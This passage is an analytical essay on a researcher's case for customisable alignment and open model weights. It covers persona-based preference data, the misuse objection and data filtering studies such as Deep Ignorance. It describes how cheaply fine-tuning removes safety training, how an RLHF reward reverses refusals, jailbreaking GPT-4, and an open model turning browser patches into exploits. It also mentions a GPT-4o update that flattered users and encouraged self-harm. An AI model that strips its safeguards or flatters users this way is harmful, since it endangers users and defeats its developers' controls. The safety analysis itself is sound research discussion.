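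This produced 162,000 conversations. The test used pairs of topics that weren't in the training data, so the chatbot couldn't pass by memorising what to avoid. When its instructions ruled a topic out, the 13-billion-parameter model mentioned it 15% of the time after training, down from 34%. Without that instruction, it mentioned the topic as often as before, so it had learned to follow the rule rather than to avoid certain subjects altogether. Its scores on general tests barely changed.

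The paper didn't test rules like respecting someone's religion, which is much harder to check than whether a reply mentions Stanford. It also left for later work forbidding two topics at once, forbidding whole categories of topic, and letting the company deploying a model set its own safety rules. The authors admitted that the method could help with censorship, but thought that letting more people make their own choices about moderation was worth that risk.

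Closed models already adapt to their users to some extent. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three models, including Claude and Gemini, and found that all three gave more collectivist answers when users stated their country. The shifts were large, between about 0.5 and 1.2 standard deviations. Writing in the user's own language made Claude's answers even more collectivist and Gemini's less so.

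A user who names a country gets answers based on the model's idea of that country. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to personal preference in Western and Latin American settings, and to local custom in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. An Indian user who disagrees with local custom may therefore get worse answers by mentioning India. Castricato wanted users to write their own rules, which would avoid this problem.

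### Testing with invented people

Testing whether a model can adapt to different people is expensive with real participants, who also don't stay the same from one test to the next. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) instead used invented people in *PERSONA*. They started from the anonymised records of real respondents to a US census survey and added personality scores, values and habits. GPT-4 removed profiles that contradicted themselves and filled in the remaining details, leaving 1,586 personas.

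The team took 3,868 controversial questions from PRISM, an earlier data set of conversations with people around the world. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing a persona, then rewrote the answer to suit one. As in Direct Principle Feedback, the two versions formed a preference pair, and the team assumed that the persona would prefer the rewrite. They made 200 pairs per persona, or 317,200 in all. When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the answers, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time.

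That is a weak check, because GPT-4 had also written both answers. The team therefore recruited 80 people, showed each of them one of 20 personas, and asked them to choose answers as that person would. Their agreement with GPT-4 was mostly substantial, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.6 to 0.8. But these people were also pretending. If they share GPT-4's stereotype of an elderly Filipino American, the score will be high even if real elderly Filipino Americans would answer differently. A better test would ask people who match the profiles what they prefer.

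The paper acknowledges that models may play marginalised groups less well and that its personas cover only the United States. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas, including this one, and found that only 35% discussed whether the personas were representative. PERSONA's use of census records puts it ahead of many of those studies. It is useful for comparing methods on the same test, but it can't replace the communities Castricato wanted to bring in.

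### Who gets to decide

Open projects don't automatically bring in those communities either. Lambert said in the interview that the people who contribute preference data to open projects are those with the time and interest to click through chatbot answers. Castricato agreed and moved on to Korea. Zhang and colleagues describe the annotators of OpenAssistant, a well-known open data set, as unrepresentative, like those of HH. For their own data set, Community Alignment, they paid 3,603 people in five countries between $28 and $90 an hour, and released 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them not in English. They called it the largest and most representative open data set of its kind. It came from Meta, a big company with the money to pay for that breadth, and it still has no Korean.

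Castricato also limited the range of views he wanted models to represent. "Who are we to say that one opinion is better than the other," he asked, "if they're both safe opinions?" Somebody still has to decide which opinions are safe, and people disagree about that too. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and raters gave different scores to the same answer about 85% of the time. Castricato didn't say who should decide what is safe, or how. If each community decides for itself, some will permit things that others consider dangerous, but a single body deciding for everybody would have much of the power he objected to the labs having.

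The labs have also become more open about their rules than his argument suggests. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in May 2023, months before the interview. Later that year, it reported training a small model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. In 2024, OpenAI began publishing its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In 2025, it surveyed about 1,000 people from around the world and revised the document in response.

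Users can now inspect many of the written rules, but not most of the data that teaches a model to follow them. They can suggest changes to the rules for a lab's own model, but the lab decides which to accept. Anyone can, however, copy a published constitution, delete a principle they dislike, as Lambert wanted to, and use the rest to train an open model.

Castricato had a commercial reason to want customisable alignment, because Synth Labs was selling it. The company wouldn't tell Metz how much it had raised, and only some of its software was to be open source. Lile told her the tools would let customers decide what alignment means "for your business or your personal preferences", as if these were the same, though they often differ. Castricato said that companies take "alignment" to mean aligning models to "my business objective". An airline could use Direct Principle Feedback to stop its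 chatbot from mentioning a cheaper rival, even if the passenger would prefer to hear about it.

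## Open weights and the risk of misuse

Castricato's third claim is that people should be able to download and change models. His current company, Overworld, allows this, though its models generate video instead of text. In January 2026 it released Waypoint-1, which draws a game-like scene frame by frame as the user presses keys and moves the mouse. *Waypoint-1-Small* has an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can alter or sell it. *Waypoint-1-Medium*, with 6.1 billion parameters, has a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an altered version to keep the same terms. Castricato had announced both licences in avaer's Hacker News thread.

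Waypoint-1.5 followed in April 2026. Overworld's *Waypoint-1.5-1B*, for desktop graphics cards, and *Waypoint-1.5-1B-360P*, for laptops, both have the Apache licence. The training data is still private. The paper *Waypoint-1.5*, by Rajpal, Matiana and colleagues, with Castricato last of 15 authors, describes it as more than 100,000 hours of gameplay. The company says this is nearly 100 times as much as Waypoint-1 had. But a commenter on Hacker News had put the first model's data at 10,000 hours, a tenth of 100,000, and Castricato replied without correcting the figure. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy without seeing the data.

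Castricato's colleagues have presented much of Overworld's case for running models at home. His co-founder Shahbuland Matiana, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *60FPS Playable AI-worlds on Consumer GPUs* (2026), said it gave people more privacy, control and freedom to experiment. Andrew Lapp, who works on training the models, said Overworld wanted to see what uses the community would find. Matiana repeated the point about freedom in GamesBeat's *Overworld releases AI-based Waypoint 1.5 real-time world simulation system*, while Castricato's only quotation there is about immersion. EleutherAI, where Castricato used to work, makes the more political argument that employees of a handful of companies should not make decisions about AI for everyone else.

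People who download the weights and run the model at home can also skip the safeguards on Overworld's hosted service, where software rewrites prompts that ask for things like sexual content or celebrities, and classifiers check the video before users see it. The model card for the laptop version warns that the hosted protections "may not transfer fully to raw checkpoint use". One safeguard stays with the weights, because Overworld removed the explicit material it found in its footage before training.

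Rajpal and colleagues also describe licensing as a safety mechanism. Overworld publishes the software that runs its models under the GPL, which requires people who distribute a modified version to share their changes. This may influence companies that build on Waypoint, but the requirement doesn't apply to someone who misuses a model in private and distributes nothing. The Apache licence on the weights doesn't ban any specific uses. The model card lists uses that Overworld considers out of bounds, but the company can't see whether people avoid them.

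These releases are weak evidence about language models, which pose different dangers. A video model can't talk someone through a biology protocol or find a flaw in a web browser, but it can still do serious harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

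### The objection to releasing weights

People raised the risk of misuse as soon as CarperAI announced its plan for an open model in 2022. In TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models*, the Forrester analyst Will McKeon-White welcomed the extra testers that open source would bring, but said that such projects needed oversight and administration to keep bad actors from misusing the models. Such oversight is hard to reconcile with a plan to publish weights, because nobody can administer them once other people have copies. McKeon-White didn't mention Castricato, and no critic seems to have made the objection against him by name. Those who have developed it since write about open models in general.

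Casper and colleagues first argue that a developer can't take back an open-weight release. They note that when an update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm in April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Safeguards on open models are also easy to remove. Developers of closed models put filters around them, but anyone who has a model's weights can run it without filters. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights aren't much harder to remove. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one team undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot for less than $200 of computing. Another found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.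 Researchers have also removed protections from closed models through a developer's paid fine-tuning service, but the developer can close that service.

Finally, the developer can't see what people do with the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers therefore can't spot patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. This is a drawback of the privacy that Matiana wants for users. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models. It calls for more caution before an open release than before a closed one, even though Z.AI has a commercial interest in openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, also warns that developers can't recall open weights and that users can remove the safeguards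 more easily.

RLHF itself poses another problem, because a library like trlX trains a model to score higher on whatever reward its user chooses. A reward for abusive text would work as well as the toy reward for writing "cats".

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, so the odds that it answers are 1 to 99. If the reward for answering is one point higher than for refusing, and β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by about 22,000, as in the earlier example, and the model then answers 99.6% of the time.

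Now suppose the model is willing to answer but doesn't know the subject, and its chance of answering correctly is one in a trillion. The same reward raises that chance to about one in 45 million. This kind of training brings out what a model already knows much more easily than it adds knowledge, so the danger in releasing weights depends heavily on what the model learned earlier. An attacker who has the right text can also fine-tune the model on it, which can teach the model facts it lacked.

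### How much risk a release adds

Supporters of open weights reply that the objection leaves out what people can already do without the model. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues developed this reply in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), arguing for measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds to that baseline. A model that repeats a textbook adds little risk if everyone can get the textbook. The US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government to be able to monitor them and act later. The size of the added risk is still uncertain, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites Kapoor's paper on this point.

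Marginal risk is the right thing to measure for a single release, but it can mislead over a series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases add up. If each new model adds 5% to the harm possible with earlier models, the total will have grown by 63% after ten releases, even though none of them looked important at the time.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but says we shouldn't mistake this for evidence of safety. That goes a little too far. Several years of open releases without such misuse are some evidence that the models released so far are safe, but much weaker evidence that stronger ones will be.

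Stronger open models are arriving quickly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap in cybersecurity is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

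An open model may add risk even if a closed model can already do the same things, because the closed model comes with filters and monitoring. A criminal may prefer a slightly weaker model without them. The months before open models catch up are more useful to defenders, who can use closed models to find and fix flaws. This head start has limits, because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

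Short gaps also mean that open models soon reach the level of ability at which the labs became worried about their own models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. By Raschka's and Epoch's figures, open models have since overtaken both in general ability. Their developers can no longer assume that these models are too far behind to be dangerous, though greater general ability doesn't prove that they have the same dangerous knowledge.

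Tse and colleagues say the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, which for now limits the danger mainly to well-resourced groups. They also leave loss of human control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that opening the weights increases that risk.

### What researchers gain from open weights

Castricato's own comment on the subject was about AI safety research. He told Interconnects in 2024 that for this work it was "always useful to have a model that would never do a refusal ever". Lambert said he had looked for one on Hugging Face while building a safety data set, and the closest he found still refused perhaps 10% to 20% of requests. Castricato had been jailbreaking GPT-4 instead. But when Lambert asked whether it still mattered to filter stock opinions and mild refusals out of training data, Castricato said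 it did in very specific situations "but not in general".

Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Anyone, including a safety researcher, can now download the kind of model Castricato wanted.

Open weights do help outside researchers. The release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent groups study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Researchers with the weights can also retrain a model to be as harmful as possible and measure what it can then do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this test necessary for judging the worst case, since attackers can retrain the model too. Some of this work can be done without a public release. A developer can run the test itself beforehand or invite outsiders in, though it then chooses the outsiders.

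A developer needs to trust its safety tests before it publishes weights. Castricato thought that a test stops being useful once it is public, because everyone optimises for it. O'Brien and colleagues found a different weakness in WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. A developer that relied on the original test could have misjudged its model's knowledge, and it can't withdraw published weights after finding the mistake.

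### Removing knowledge before release

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether a developer could make open weights safer by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. It came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, and Castricato was not an author. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data. For another, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from research on dangerous biology, which eliminated about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a less strict version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage and restored those it classified as harmless. This classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

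The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer about dangerous biology without seeing the other options.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not remove this resistance, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

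Filtered models could still use information they were given, and could usually find an answer contained in a paper's abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not many, since anyone who can run 100 could easily run more. They think the harder part for an attacker is getting good training text. The WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

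The models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and not trained as chatbots. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can work, but not how long it would protect a frontier model. Casper and colleagues cite a separate study that found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

Filtering also seems to work much better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers filtered out toxic text, but their models did not reliably resist producing it. This fits the odds example above, in which a reward easily reversed a refusal but could hardly produce a fact the model hadn't learned. Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model without the knowledge to attack Firefox might also be unable to help Mozilla fix it.

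### Code, data and reward models

The objection applies more strongly to weights than to the other parts of an RLHF pipeline. Nobody can recall code, data or weights once they are published, but weights are the most help to someone who wants to do harm, because they contain the results of pretraining, which few people can afford to repeat.

Training code helps an attacker much less than open weights do. trlX contains no knowledge of biology or hacking, so its user has to supply a model that does. Nor is it needed to remove a model's refusals, which researchers have done by ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples. A better library might save attackers some work, as it would for everyone else. Withdrawing trlX now would achieve nothing, because other libraries do the same job.

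Someone could use a reward model that recognises harmful answers to train another model to give them. The model being trained would still have to supply the knowledge, because the reward model would only judge which answers are harmful. But a reward model is usually a language model, so a very capable one could carry the same risks as any other open-weight model.

The risk of misuse from releasing data depends on what the data contains. Most preference data just records which answers people liked, and publishing it can make models safer. Lambert told Interconnects that he had advised someone on Meta's Llama team to release its safety data so that others could use it on any open model. Castricato agreed, but said only "yeah".

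*Deep Ignorance* is an unusual case in which the data was more sensitive than the weights. It released the models and the filtering code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents it had filtered out, since they would have given an attacker a ready-made set of text for restoring the missing knowledge.

Tse and colleagues limit their framework to general-purpose models whose dangerous capabilities are at or near the frontier, to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. The framework therefore doesn't cover trlX, the Pink Elephants models or Waypoint. This makes the misuse objection weak against most of what Castricato has helped release, but strong against a rule that developers should open all weights.

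A developer that withholds a frontier model's weights can still publish much of how it made the model safe. Casper and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to publish more of this too. These developers' model cards often omit how much data they filtered out and how much computing power they used to filter it.
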